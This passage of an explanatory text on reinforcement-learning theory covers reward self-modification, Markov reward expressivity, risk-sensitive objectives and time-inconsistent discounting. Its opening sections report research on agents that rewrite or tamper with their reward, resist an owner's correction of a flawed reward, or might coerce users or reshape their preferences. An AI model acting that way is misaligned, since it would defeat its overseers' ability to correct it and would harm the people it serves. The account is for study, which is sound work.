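An embedded agent may be able to change its own reward function. Suppose the program that runs the factory can spend a week replacing its reward function with one that gives 10 every week, whatever happens. The week spent on the replacement earns nothing and leaves a good machine good. If we score each later week with the reward function in force that week, the replacement is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90, compared with 27.59 for running the factory well. If we score all future weeks with the present function, the replacement is worth at most 0.9 × 27.59 = 24.83, so the program keeps its present reward function.

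*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves general versions of both results. Its example is a chess program that discovers a command for setting its own utility function to 1. A "hedonistic" agent issues the command because it judges the future by the utility function it will have then. A "realistic" agent judges the future by its present function and foresees how its later self will act. It doesn't issue the command, because its later self would stop trying to win. An "ignorant" agent also uses its present function but assumes that its present policy will continue whatever it changes. It is therefore indifferent to changing itself and may do so by accident.

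*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) showed that a realistic agent has an optimal policy under which it never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues later proved that every modification such an agent makes under an optimal policy is harmless by the agent's original standard.

That standard may be wrong. If the reward of 2 for running a worn machine ignores refunds to customers, the owner will want to correct it, but a realistic program evaluates the correction by the old numbers and resists it. The theorem also covers only changes to the agent itself, so it does not rule out the chess program tampering with the game to make the software report a win.

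*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) compared several agent designs in a small grid world. The designer wants the agent to bring diamonds to a goal area, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Passing the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1.

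| What the agent maximises | Optimal behaviour |
|---|---|
| Reward from whichever function is in force at each step | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Reward from the present function, foreseeing how a change would affect its later actions | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Reward from the present function, ignoring such effects | Does not avoid the user or use the tiles, and collects diamonds |
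| Reward from the intended function, which it learns about from the user | Goes to the user at once, then collects diamonds |

The agent in the third row accepts correction because it plans as if its current function would guide all its later actions. For the same reason, it won't protect that function from accidental changes. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally behave this way, because its updates assume that later actions will be optimal, whatever the agent actually does.

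The fourth design gives the agent a reason to seek information about what the user wants, much as the agent in the tiger problem gives up some reward to listen. This is usually desirable, but Everitt and colleagues warn that the agent could go as far as interrogating the user by force. The design also depends on a correct account of how the user's behaviour reveals the intended goal. The agent cannot learn this account from data because it never observes the intended reward. Demski and Garrabrant add that even an agent that correctly treats human preferences as the source of value might change those preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

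The guarantees for the middle two designs assume that the reward function has no direct effect on the world. For example, if others can read the function, an agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

### Does learning have an end?

The discussion so far has assumed that there is a best policy to find. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue that this assumption has narrowed the field. Because the standard model guarantees an optimal policy, researchers design agents that search for one and can stop learning once they find it. Abel and colleagues prefer to treat learning as continual adaptation, with agents that keep improving and may never reach a final answer. They also object that the field has a standard model of an environment but none of an agent, and question whether reward can express every goal.

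In Q-learning, the shrinking step sizes that find the solution in a fixed world work worse than a constant step when the world changes. If the machine's wear rate changes after 1,000 observations, an estimate that uses steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on needs another 1,000 to cover half the distance to the new value. With a constant step of 0.1 it needs about seven, though it never settles.

Bayes-adaptive control suggests that endless adaptation can itself be the solution to a decision problem. If the agent has a prior over the ways in which the wear rate might change, there is again a fixed optimal policy, and under it the agent keeps learning for as long as the rate can change. In their paper on self-modification, Everitt and colleagues similarly count Q-learning as a single policy from histories to actions, even though its choice in each state changes as it learns.

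The reply works only if the agent can represent the possible changes and compute the policy, which an agent much smaller than its world cannot do. Abel and colleagues list embedded agency and limited resources among the subjects that researchers neglect because they usually focus on environments. The fixed optimum still exists in theory for such agents, but it is of little use as a target, and Abel and colleagues leave open how to measure progress without it. A practical test could compare an agent's reward with that of other agents of the same size in the same changing world, though the result would depend on which changes the test included, much as AIXI's score depends on the prior.

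*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) takes the criticism further and proposes complementing reward maximisation with an open-ended search for novelty, modelled on evolution. It also draws on theories of the origin of life for an account of what an agent is, which reinforcement learning lacks.

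## Which goals can be expressed as a sum of rewards?

The agents described so far, from the factory owner to AIXI, all maximise a sum of rewards. In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. This does not mean that agents seek pleasure. In *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, which reports a 2023 discussion between Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas, Taha gives the example of an athlete who endures painful training to achieve a later goal.

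The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that if McCarthy's definition and Sutton's reward hypothesis are both right, solving reinforcement learning is enough to build artificial intelligence. Abel and colleagues list the hypothesis as the third dogma in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*.

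The Bellman equation adds $r(s,a)$ to the value of the next state, so dynamic programming needs a reward that depends only on the current state and action, called a *Markov reward*. Suppose the factory owner wants to reward only the first repair. The states "good" and "worn" do not show whether a repair has already taken place, so the owner has to add that fact to the state, which doubles the number of states. A reward that depended on everything that had happened would require a separate value for every history. The practical question is therefore which goals a Markov reward can express when the state is fixed.

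### What counts as a task

A Markov reward can always express a goal that is a single policy picking one action in each state. The reward is 1 for the policy's action and 0 for any other. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call the problem "rather trivial" when a goal is defined this way. Such a reward is of little use, because the designer has to know the right policy before writing the reward.

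In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied more demanding definitions of a task, which a designer has to convey to a learning agent through rewards alone. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, all of which should be optimal while every other policy is worse. It may also be an ordering of policies, with some excellent, some good and some to avoid, or an ordering of trajectories, which are fixed-length sequences of states and actions. One trajectory task is to reach the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a halfway point within twenty.

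For each kind of task, they proved that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward expresses. In an environment with only one state, however, Alice can express any set of acceptable policies by giving a reward of 1 for the acceptable actions and 0 for the rest.

### Choosing differently in two states

Their main example has two states with two actions in each, and the task is to choose a different action in each state. Suppose an owner alternates weekly between two factories and, on each visit, orders that factory's parts from supplier A or supplier B. The owner wants the factories to use different suppliers, so that one supplier's bankruptcy cannot stop both. The state is the factory the owner is visiting.

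Let $a_1$ and $b_1$ be the rewards for ordering from A and from B at the first factory, and $a_2$ and $b_2$ the rewards at the second. Starting from the first factory, the four policies are worth the following amounts, each multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma^2)$:

| First factory | Second factory | Value | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | $a_1 + \gamma b_2$ | Yes |
| B | A | $b_1 + \gamma a_2$ | Yes |
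| A | A | $a_1 + \gamma a_2$ | No |
| B | B | $b_1 + \gamma b_2$ | No |

The values of the two acceptable policies have the same sum as the values of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies have the highest value, $M$, the unacceptable values add up to $2M$. Neither can be above $M$, so both equal $M$. Any reward that makes both "choose differently" policies optimal therefore makes both "choose the same" policies optimal too. This happens because the Bellman equation compares the actions in each state separately, so if both actions are best in both states, every combination of them is optimal.

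A weaker requirement can sometimes be expressed when a stricter one can't. Suppose Alice wants every acceptable policy to beat every unacceptable one, but doesn't need the acceptable ones to be equally good. This is still impossible for the two factories, because two numbers cannot both be larger than two others with the same sum. But if the owner objects only to using B at both factories, a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B ranks the other three policies above that one.

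Abel and colleagues also found an efficient way to test whether a task is expressible. Given a set of acceptable policies, a linear program looks for rewards that make them all equally good and better than every other policy that differs from one of them in a single action. It either finds such rewards or shows that none exist. The researchers ran this test on random sets of policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting some sets were inexpressible, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Since people do not choose their goals at random, these results do not show how often a designer's goal will be inexpressible.

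A task can also require a different reward function in each of two environments, so Alice may have to know which environment Bob will be in.

### Several objectives

Skalse and Abate require a reward that ranks all policies correctly, including the poor ones, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimal policy. The reward therefore has to correctly rank the policies that training might produce.

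They proved that when there are several objectives, a single Markov reward ranks policies correctly only if the ranking is by a weighted sum of those objectives. Except in degenerate cases, this rules out putting safety strictly before profit, judging a policy by the objective it serves worst, and maximising profit subject to a minimum level of safety.

Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, gives a small example of a goal with such a minimum. An agent starts on the left or on the right, and only the first step counts. On the left it can stay or move right, while on the right it has no choice. One can call the two scores profit and safety:

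| What happens | Profit | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Starts on the left and stays | 0 | 0 |
| Starts on the left and moves | 1 | −1 |
| Starts on the right | 1 | 1 |

The agent must maximise expected profit while keeping expected safety at zero or above. Suppose it starts on the left with probability 3/4. If it always moves, expected safety is −0.5, which is too low. If it always stays, expected profit is only 0.25. The best policy is to move with probability 1/3, which brings expected safety to zero and raises expected profit to 0.5.

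No Markov reward makes this the only optimal policy, because every Markov reward has at least one deterministic optimal policy. Adding the safety score to the profit with a weight λ does not work either. Moving earns 1 − λ and staying earns 0, so the agent always moves if λ is below 1 and never moves if λ is above 1. At λ = 1 every policy is optimal, including those that are not safe enough.

### Risk and possibility

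Economists often represent caution by replacing a sum of money with its logarithm or square root, so that each further dollar counts for less. Skalse and Abate proved that no Markov reward can express this kind of caution about an agent's total discounted reward when γ is at least 0.5. This is because, if two reward functions rank all trajectories the same way, the total under one is always a positive multiple of the total under the other, plus a constant.

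A cautious agent's choices can depend on what it already has. Consider an agent that maximises the expected square root of its total earnings and can take either 5 for certain or an even chance of 11 or nothing. If it has earned nothing so far, the certain 5 is better, with an expected square root of 2.24 against 1.66 for the gamble. If it has already earned 100, the gamble is slightly better, at 10.27 against 10.25.

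Other instructions concern what an agent could do rather than what it does. For example, an agent can obey "always be able to return to the start" without ever returning. Skalse and Abate call these *modal* tasks. In a known environment, a designer can list the states the agent cannot return from and penalise it for entering them. But a change in the environment, such as a bridge collapsing, can make the list wrong, and no single Markov reward expresses the task in every environment. Skalse and Abate argue that making such lists defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is meant for unknown environments. This objection is weaker when the agent trains in a simulator, where a program can compute the list, although the list may not fit the real world.

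### Five axioms

Bowling and colleagues looked for the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds. They define a goal as a preference among *histories*, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and among lotteries that produce histories with given probabilities. They count one policy as better than another if, from some time onward, the agent always prefers the first policy's histories to the second's.

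This definition does not refer to the environment, and it rules out one of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples, in which two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches. These policies produce the same histories, so under this definition nobody can prefer one to the other.

Four of their conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice.

| Axiom | What it requires | A goal it excludes |
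|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good | Treating justice and mercy as impossible to compare |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged | Maximising profit subject to a minimum expected safety |
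| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B | Putting safety strictly before profit |

Szepesvári's example shows how requiring a minimum level of safety violates independence. Staying on the left is better than moving, because moving has a safety score of −1. But the ranking reverses when each is mixed half and half with starting on the right. The mixture with staying has an expected profit of 0.5, while the mixture with moving has an expected profit of 1 and an expected safety of 0, which just meets the minimum. The example also violates continuity. A mixture of moving and starting on the right is unacceptable if the probability of moving is above 1/2, and otherwise it is strictly better than staying, so no mixture is exactly as good as staying.

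Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a preference satisfies these four axioms exactly when one can give every history $h$ a number $u(h)$, its *utility*, such that a better lottery always has a higher expected utility. The hypothesis then seems to follow at once. The reward for a step $t$ after a history $h$ can simply be the increase in utility:

$$r(t;h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

Here $h \cdot t$ is the history $h$ followed by the step $t$. When these rewards are added up, the intermediate utilities cancel, leaving the utility of the whole history. But each reward can depend on the entire history so far. For the owner who wants total earnings as close as possible to 10, let utility fall by 1 for each unit of distance from 10. A week that earns 2 then has a reward of +2 if the owner has earned 8 so far, and −2 if the owner has already earned 10. The first four axioms therefore guarantee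 that a reward exists, but not that it is Markov.

### From the fifth axiom to a Markov reward

Bowling and colleagues' fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, supplies what is missing. Let $t \cdot A$ be the lottery $A$ with the step $t$ placed before it. For every step $t$ there must be a number $\gamma(t)$ from 0 to 1 such that, for all lotteries $A$ and $B$, the following two mixtures are equally good:

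$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}\,(t \cdot A) + \frac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}\,B \;\;\sim\;\; \frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}\,(t \cdot B) + \frac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}\,A$$

The case $\gamma(t) = 1$ is the easiest to interpret. The agent will get one of two futures, each with probability 1/2, and one of them will come after the step $t$. The axiom requires the agent not to care which one. To see what the axiom implies in general, take the expected utility of each side, multiply by $1+\gamma(t)$ and rearrange:

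$$u(t \cdot A) - \gamma(t)\,u(A) = u(t \cdot B) - \gamma(t)\,u(B)$$

The left side involves only $A$ and the right side only $B$, yet they are equal for every choice of $A$ and $B$. Their common value can therefore depend only on the step $t$. Calling it $r(t)$ gives, for every history $h$,

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Like the Bellman equation, this adds an immediate reward to the discounted value of what follows. If the empty history has a utility of zero, $r(t)$ is the utility of the step on its own. Bowling and colleagues proved that a preference has a Markov reward of this kind exactly when it satisfies all five axioms. They formalised this result, the *Markov reward theorem*, in Lean.

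In the equation, a step multiplies the difference in utility between any two continuations by $\gamma(t)$. The step can shrink or remove this difference, but the fifth axiom excludes reversing which continuation is better. In the machine problem, a good week is worth 4 and a worn one 2. After a week of repair they are worth 3.6 and 1.8, so the difference falls from 2 to 1.8. The owner with two factories violates the axiom because ordering from A makes B the better choice next week, and vice versa.

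The preference also determines the discount factor, which may vary from step to step. A constant $\gamma(t)$ below 1 gives ordinary discounting, while $\gamma(t) = 1$ gives total or average reward. A value of 0 marks the end of an episode, and later rewards do not count.

Psychologists have shown in many experiments that people often violate these axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that the theorem is about goals, and that someone can have a consistent goal and still pursue it badly. The goal may also belong to a designer who sees more than the agent does. The theorem then applies to the designer's observations, and the designer computes the reward and passes it to the agent.

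### Reward as notation for a preference

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares a reward function to a sentence. A reward of 7 has no meaning on its own, and the reward function has meaning only because it ranks policies. Giving the factory owner rewards of 8, 4 and 0 instead of 4, 2 and 0 doubles every reward but changes no preference, much as rewording a sentence can leave its meaning the same. Other rewards can also fit the same behaviour. But some changes that look harmless alter the meaning. If a runner is rewarded for every increase in speed and not penalised for slowing down, the best policy is to slow down and speed up again forever.

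On this view, Markov rewards are one of many languages for expressing goals, and they are popular partly because they make dynamic programming easy. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 such languages. They include linear temporal logic, which builds conditions from terms such as "always" and "eventually", and the *reward machine*, which gives the reward function a small memory. Each of these can express a task that the other cannot. The languages that can express everything in the comparison are probably too hard to optimise in general, so a designer has to trade expressive power against ease of computation.

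The theorems also leave the designer to find the right numbers. Bowling and colleagues describe an efficient algorithm that constructs the reward and discount from a preference that satisfies the axioms, but someone has to supply the preference, and few people could put a number on how bad it is for a robot to scuff a wall.

### What a larger state can restore

Defenders of the hypothesis can answer many of the counterexamples by enlarging the state. If the state includes the supplier that the owner used last week, a reward of 1 for using the other supplier makes "choose differently" optimal and "choose the same" worse. If the state includes total earnings, the cautious agent's reward at each step can be the increase in the square root of those earnings. If the state is the whole history, the reward $r(t;h)$ is itself a Markov reward, so every goal that satisfies the first four axioms can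 be expressed. Enlarging the state requires more computation, but only a little more when a few facts about the past are enough.

Enlarging the state does not help with goals that violate the first four axioms, because the agent still maximises an expected sum. In Szepesvári's example, even if the agent remembered its entire past, any reward would still have a deterministic optimal policy. Defenders have to argue instead that such goals are mistaken or that a reward can come close enough. The second argument is fairly good for strict priorities. In a finite, known environment, a large enough weight on safety gives the same optimal policies as putting safety strictly first, though it ranks some other policies differently. Designers may not really want a minimum expected level of safety, since it allows the agent to do something harmful today because it was likely to be safe on other days.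 A penalty for each accident may be closer to what they had in mind.

Hamidi and Deacon argue that living things have goals that a sum of rewards cannot express. They do not dispute the theorem, and they accept that a state can record when hunger matters more than thirst. They first object to completeness, because evolution produces both grass and grasshoppers and there is no fact about which is the better solution. That seems true, but completeness is a condition on one agent's preferences, and neither the grass nor the grasshopper has to rank the two. They also object to independence. An animal has to keep its temperature and energy reserves within survivable limits, so it may face a constrained problem, such as gathering food while keeping the risk of death below some level. This is a counterexample if the limit applies to the probability of death. If the animal just dies when its reserves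 run out, an ordinary reward can represent this, with death as a state that gives no further reward.

Replying that the state can be enlarged also assumes that somebody provides the state. Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026) argue in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning* that agents usually have to construct it themselves, often by changing their surroundings. For example, a man with Alzheimer's disease writes addresses in a notebook, and expert Tetris players rotate a falling piece on the screen although they could do it in their heads. Such actions earn no reward directly. Without an adequate state, learning rules based on Bellman's equation treat the benefits of these actions as noise, so an agent may discover them only by luck. Harutyunyan and colleagues conclude that reward maximisation needs a second principle, *coherence*, which is a good fit between the agent and its environment. They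 propose representing coherence by replacing the real numbers in the value function with complex ones, but they leave the algorithms to later work and report no experiments.

They accept that the full history is always an adequate state, and that preparing one's surroundings may and should lead to more reward. Their argument is therefore mainly about how agents learn, and they do not identify a goal that rewards cannot express. In the tiger problem, an agent with the right model listens without any separate reward for information. An agent without such a model may well need another incentive to start listening, but that incentive could help it pursue the same goal.

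## When does an agent's best plan change as time passes?

Temporal γ-indifference implies that adding the same first step to two futures never reverses which one is better. Many plausible preferences lack this property and can lead to *time inconsistency*, in which an agent chooses its best plan, sees everything happen as expected, and still drops the plan halfway because another plan has become better by the agent's own standard.

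Suppose an agent can have a reward of 10 on day ten or a reward of 15 on day eleven. It values each reward by dividing the reward's size by one plus the number of days until it arrives.

| Day of the comparison | Value of the 10 | Value of the 15 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 1.25 | Wait for the 15 |
| 8 | 3.33 | 3.75 | Wait for the 15 |
| 9 | 5 | 5 | Tie |
| 10 | 10 | 7.5 | Take the 10 |

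With a constant discount factor of 0.9, the reward of 15 is worth 1.35 times as much as the reward of 10 on every day. The two are worth 4.71 and 3.49 on day 0, and 13.5 and 10 on day 10, so the agent waits as planned.

Dividing by the delay in this way is called *hyperbolic discounting*, and people often choose as if they discounted this way. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) cites research in which many people preferred 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, but preferred 100 dollars today to 110 dollars tomorrow.

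### Which ways of discounting are consistent

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, traced the problem to whether the weight on a reward depends on its date or on how far away that date is. He might give extra weight to champagne on 26 September, his birthday, and that weight stays the same as the day approaches. A weight based on how far away the reward is changes as time passes. Even hyperbolic discounting is consistent if the agent always measures the delay from day 0, because on day ten it still compares 10/11 with 15/12, as it did on day 0.

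If the weight depends only on the delay, a constant discount factor is the only consistent choice. Let $w(n)$ be the weight on a reward $n$ days away. Whether the agent prefers the 15 to the 10 depends on the ratio $w(n+1)/w(n)$, where $n$ is the delay until the 10. Under hyperbolic discounting this ratio is 11/12 on day 0 and 1/2 on day ten, and the agent switches to the 10 when the ratio falls below 10/15. Whenever the ratio differs between two delays, the agent ranks some pair of rewards differently at those delays. A consistent agent therefore has the same ratio $\gamma$ at every delay, so $w(n) = \gamma^n$.

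Lattimore and Hutter generalise this to agents whose weights change with age. Let $d_t^k$ be the weight that an agent of age $k$ puts on a reward at date $t$. The agent is consistent in every environment exactly when

$$d_t^k = \alpha_k\, d_t^1 \quad \text{for all } t \ge k$$

so that growing older multiplies all the remaining weights by the same number. An owner who counts every week equally until the factory closes on a known date satisfies this condition. *A Model-Free Universal AI* gives the Bellman equation for such cases. With a fixed weight $w_t$ for each date, and $\Gamma_t$ for the sum of the weights from $t$ onward, the version for the best policy is

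$$V_t(s) = \max_a \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\Big[\, w_t\, r(s,a) + \Gamma_{t+1} \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s') \Big]$$

The value is now a weighted average of future rewards, and it depends on the date as well as the state.

An agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead does not satisfy the condition. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can collect a single reward at any step, and the reward grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. An agent that counts only rewards from the current step and the next always prefers to collect at the next step, so it postpones forever and earns nothing. An agent with discount factor γ = 0.9 collects 3/4 at the third step.

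Most lookahead programs, including those for chess, plan over such a moving horizon. Lattimore and Hutter think serious problems are rare in games, presumably because few games have such a reward structure. A change of plan can also be harmless. An owner with γ = 0.9 who always plans three weeks ahead will repair a worn machine now, but plans to run it if it is worn in the last two weeks of the plan. Because the end of the plan keeps moving, the owner repairs the machine every time it is worn, which is the best policy for an endless horizon. Lattimore and Hutter also prove that small changes in the weights cause only small losses, so rounding errors in γ cause little loss.

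### Binding later choices or planning around them

Strotz described two remedies for someone who foresees the change. One is *precommitment*, removing the later option or attaching a penalty to it. On day 0, the agent with the hyperbolic discount would give up as much as 0.34 in reward to make sure that it waits for the 15. Strotz had his salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, even though he lost interest by doing so. He thought people would bind themselves more often if uncertainty about their future tastes and opportunities did not give them a reason to keep their options open.

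The other remedy is *consistent planning*, in which the agent considers only plans that it will carry out. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each step as a separate player in a game. In their example, an agent can take a reward of 4 at the first step and finish, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, it can take 3 at the second step, or take 1 there and 3 at the third. At the first step, it weights rewards at the three steps by 2, 1 and 2, but at the second step, it weights rewards at the remaining two by 3 and 1.

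| Rewards | Value at the first step | Value at the second step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | |
| 1, then 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, then 1, then 3 | 9 | 6 |

An agent that does not foresee that its best plan will change continues, expecting a value of 9, but gets 5. An agent that foresees the change takes the 4 immediately, for a value of 8. Only an agent that can commit to its original plan gets 9.

Consistent planning still uses backward induction, but each step has its own weights. The result is a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, a policy from which no player would gain by departing alone at any point. Lattimore and Hutter prove that one exists under mild conditions, but there may be several. The growing-reward example has two, collecting at every odd step or at every even step, because each player prefers to wait if the next one will collect and otherwise collects now. The first equilibrium yields 1/2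 and the second 2/3, and the theory does not determine which one the players will follow. Consistent planning also does not help the agent choosing between 10 and 15, which has no earlier action to adjust and can only predict that it will take the 10.

### When caution changes the plan

Some attitudes to risk cause the same problem without any discounting. A cautious agent might maximise the average of the worst 10% of outcomes, a measure called *conditional value-at-risk* that banking regulators also use. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example with two stages. An action gives a reward of 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a second choice, between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1.

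At the start, a plan to take the gamble has a 1% chance of −2, a 9% chance of 1 and a 90% chance of 2. The average of its worst 10% is

$$\frac{0.01 \times (-2) + 0.09 \times 1}{0.1} = 0.7$$

At the start, the possible outcomes of the second choice make up the worst 10%, so the agent in effect compares the ordinary averages of the two options, 0.7 for the gamble and 0 for the certain option, and plans to gamble. If it reaches the second choice, the worst 10% of the gamble is the −2, so it now prefers the certain 0, even though it knew from the start that it might get there.

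The agent can keep its plan by raising the percentage from 10 to 100 when it reaches the second choice. Alternatively, it can apply the tail average one stage at a time, replacing the average in the Bellman equation with a tail average. The second choice and the first action are then both worth 0, and the agent plans from the start to take the certain 0. This *nested* measure is consistent, but the caution compounds over many stages. In a longer version of the problem, Gagne and Dayan show that an agent using it accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid an extremely remote chance of losing 5.

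### A decomposition that gives the wrong answer

In 2015 Chow and colleagues proposed a dynamic programming method for the tail average that adjusts the percentage at each step and includes the current percentage in the state. Several later papers adopted it, including one on planning the motion of automated vehicles. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the method can fail even in a problem with a single decision.

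In this example, an agent maximises the average of the worst half of its outcomes. It starts in one of two equally likely states. In the first, a safe action gives a reward of 0, and a risky action gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. The second state always gives 10. If the agent chooses the safe action, the worst half of outcomes averages 0. If it chooses the risky one, the worst half consists of the −50s and some of the 10s, and averages −14. The best achievable score is therefore 0.

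The method divides the worst half between the two states. If a share ζ comes from the first state, the two actions score

$$\text{safe: } 10 - 10\zeta, \qquad \text{risky: } \max\{10 - 60\zeta,\; 90\zeta - 50\}$$

For a fixed action, the correct tail average is the lowest score over all values of ζ, which is 0 for the safe action (at ζ = 1) and −14 for the risky one (at ζ = 0.4). The dynamic program instead chooses the better action separately for each ζ and then takes the lowest of those scores, which is 4, at ζ = 0.6. No policy achieves 4, because the agent has to choose one action, and that action determines where the worst outcomes lie. The error comes from the order of these steps, so a finer grid of percentages does not remove it.

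Hau and colleagues show that a similar decomposition is exact for a *quantile*, such as the level that returns fall below at most 10% of the time. The formula for a quantile takes a maximum over the shares, and two maximisations give the same result in either order. This shortcut does not work for a tail average.

### Keeping account of what has been earned

The tail average has another formula that avoids the problem. For total reward $G$ and a tail of size α, it is

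$$\max_z \Big[\, z - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(z - G,\, 0)\big] \Big]$$

where $z$ is a target and the expectation is the average shortfall below it. Choosing a policy and choosing a target are both maximisations, so their order does not matter. For a given target, the agent minimises an ordinary expected value, and the Bellman equation holds once the state includes the reward so far.

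In Gagne and Dayan's example, $z = 1$ is an optimal target. At the second choice, the gamble falls short of this target by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 on average, while the certain outcome of 0 falls short by 1, so the agent gambles, as planned. Its score at the start is 1 − 0.1 × 0.3/0.1 = 0.7, the same as before.

Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott introduced this method for the tail average in 2011. Ávila Pires and colleagues extended it to many other objectives with their *stock*, the running total that lets their Pong agent aim for a particular score. One such objective is the average of the best outcomes, which suits a search for new algorithms, where one excellent result is valuable and poor ones can be thrown away. They require that the objective's ranking be preserved when averaging over possible next states and when multiplying all returns by γ. Dynamic programming can fail if either property is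 missing, and an infinite horizon also seems to need some form of continuity. However, the running total can take any value within a range, so even a problem with a few states becomes continuous.

The stock lets the agent compute and follow the plan that was best at the start, but it does not give the agent a reason to still prefer that plan later. If the agent recalculated its tail average at the second choice, it would set a new target of 0 and choose the option with a certain outcome of 0. Stock augmentation therefore resembles precommitment, with the original target stored in memory.

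### Objectives that have their own Bellman equations

Some objectives other than expected total reward need no extra memory. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, studied finite problems without discounting and asked which utilities of total reward dynamic programming can optimise exactly with the original states. Only linear and exponential utilities qualify, even if the algorithm keeps track of the whole distribution of returns. For the exponential kind, Howard and James Matheson gave the equation in 1972. With a fixed reward for each action, it is

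$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \log \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{\lambda \max_{a'} Q(s',a')}$$

A negative λ makes the agent cautious. The equation works because $e^{\lambda(\text{past}+\text{future})}$ is a product, so past earnings multiply every option's score by the same factor. With λ = −1, the agent in the two-stage example prefers the certain 0 at the start, by 1.51 to 1.47, and again at the second choice, by 0 to −0.07.

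The best and worst moments on a path also have equations of their own when chance plays no part. If $f(s,a)$ is the next state, $r(s)$ scores closeness to a goal and $q(s)$ scores distance from danger, the equations are

$$V_{\text{best}}(s) = \max\Big\{ r(s),\; \max_a V_{\text{best}}(f(s,a)) \Big\}, \qquad V_{\text{worst}}(s) = \min\Big\{ q(s),\; \max_a V_{\text{worst}}(f(s,a)) \Big\}$$

When transitions are deterministic, a very good or very bad moment in the past can make later choices irrelevant, but it never reverses their ranking. It can reverse their ranking by expected score if transitions are random, as the weakest-link example showed.

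Combinations of such goals can require memory. Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, consider an agent that has to reach two goals in either order. Suppose it starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at each end. If its policy depends only on its position and sends it left from the middle, it goes left again every time it returns there and never reaches the right-hand goal. The state therefore has to include the best score so far for each goal.

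Sharpless and colleagues prove that one can nevertheless find the optimal value by solving three simpler problems. The first two give $V_1(s)$ and $V_2(s)$, the best scores still attainable for each goal alone. The third is to reach a state with the highest possible value of

$$\max\big\{ \min\{r_1(s),\, V_2(s)\},\; \min\{r_2(s),\, V_1(s)\} \big\}$$

which is high where the agent has reached one goal and can still reach the other. If the room at the left end locks behind the agent, $V_2$ is low there, so the agent goes right first. They solve the problem of reaching a goal and staying safe afterward in a similar way. In one of their simulations, an F-16 learns to enter a target airspace without crashing later.

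### A goal needs a date

With a constant discount factor and a correct model, an agent gains nothing by restricting its later choices, because it will make the ones it would choose now. An inconsistent agent has a reason to restrict them and, later, a reason to undo the restriction. A dealer could sell the hyperbolic agent a contract on day 0 to wait for the 15, at a price of 0.3, and then sell it a release on day ten at a price of 2. Each trade looks worthwhile to the agent at the time. On day ten, for example, taking the 10 and paying 2 leaves it with 8, which is more than the 15's discounted value of 7.5. The agent ends up with the 10 it would have taken without the contract, and has paid 2.3 in total. It would have refused the contract if it had foreseen the offer of a release.

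Strotz concluded that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals", and that it is unclear whose preferences should count. He suggested trusting people to divide their resources among future dates as long as none of the dates is near, but he thought the ethical questions might be unanswerable.

Two programs that start with the same rewards and discounting rule may end up with different lasting goals if they gain the ability to rewrite themselves at different times. If the hyperbolic agent can edit its own discounting on day 0 and foresees its change of mind, it has reason to make that day's weights permanent, and it will then wait for the reward of 15. If it first gains this ability on day 10, it will take the reward of 10 and make that day's weights permanent instead.

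## What does optimal behaviour reveal about the goal behind it?

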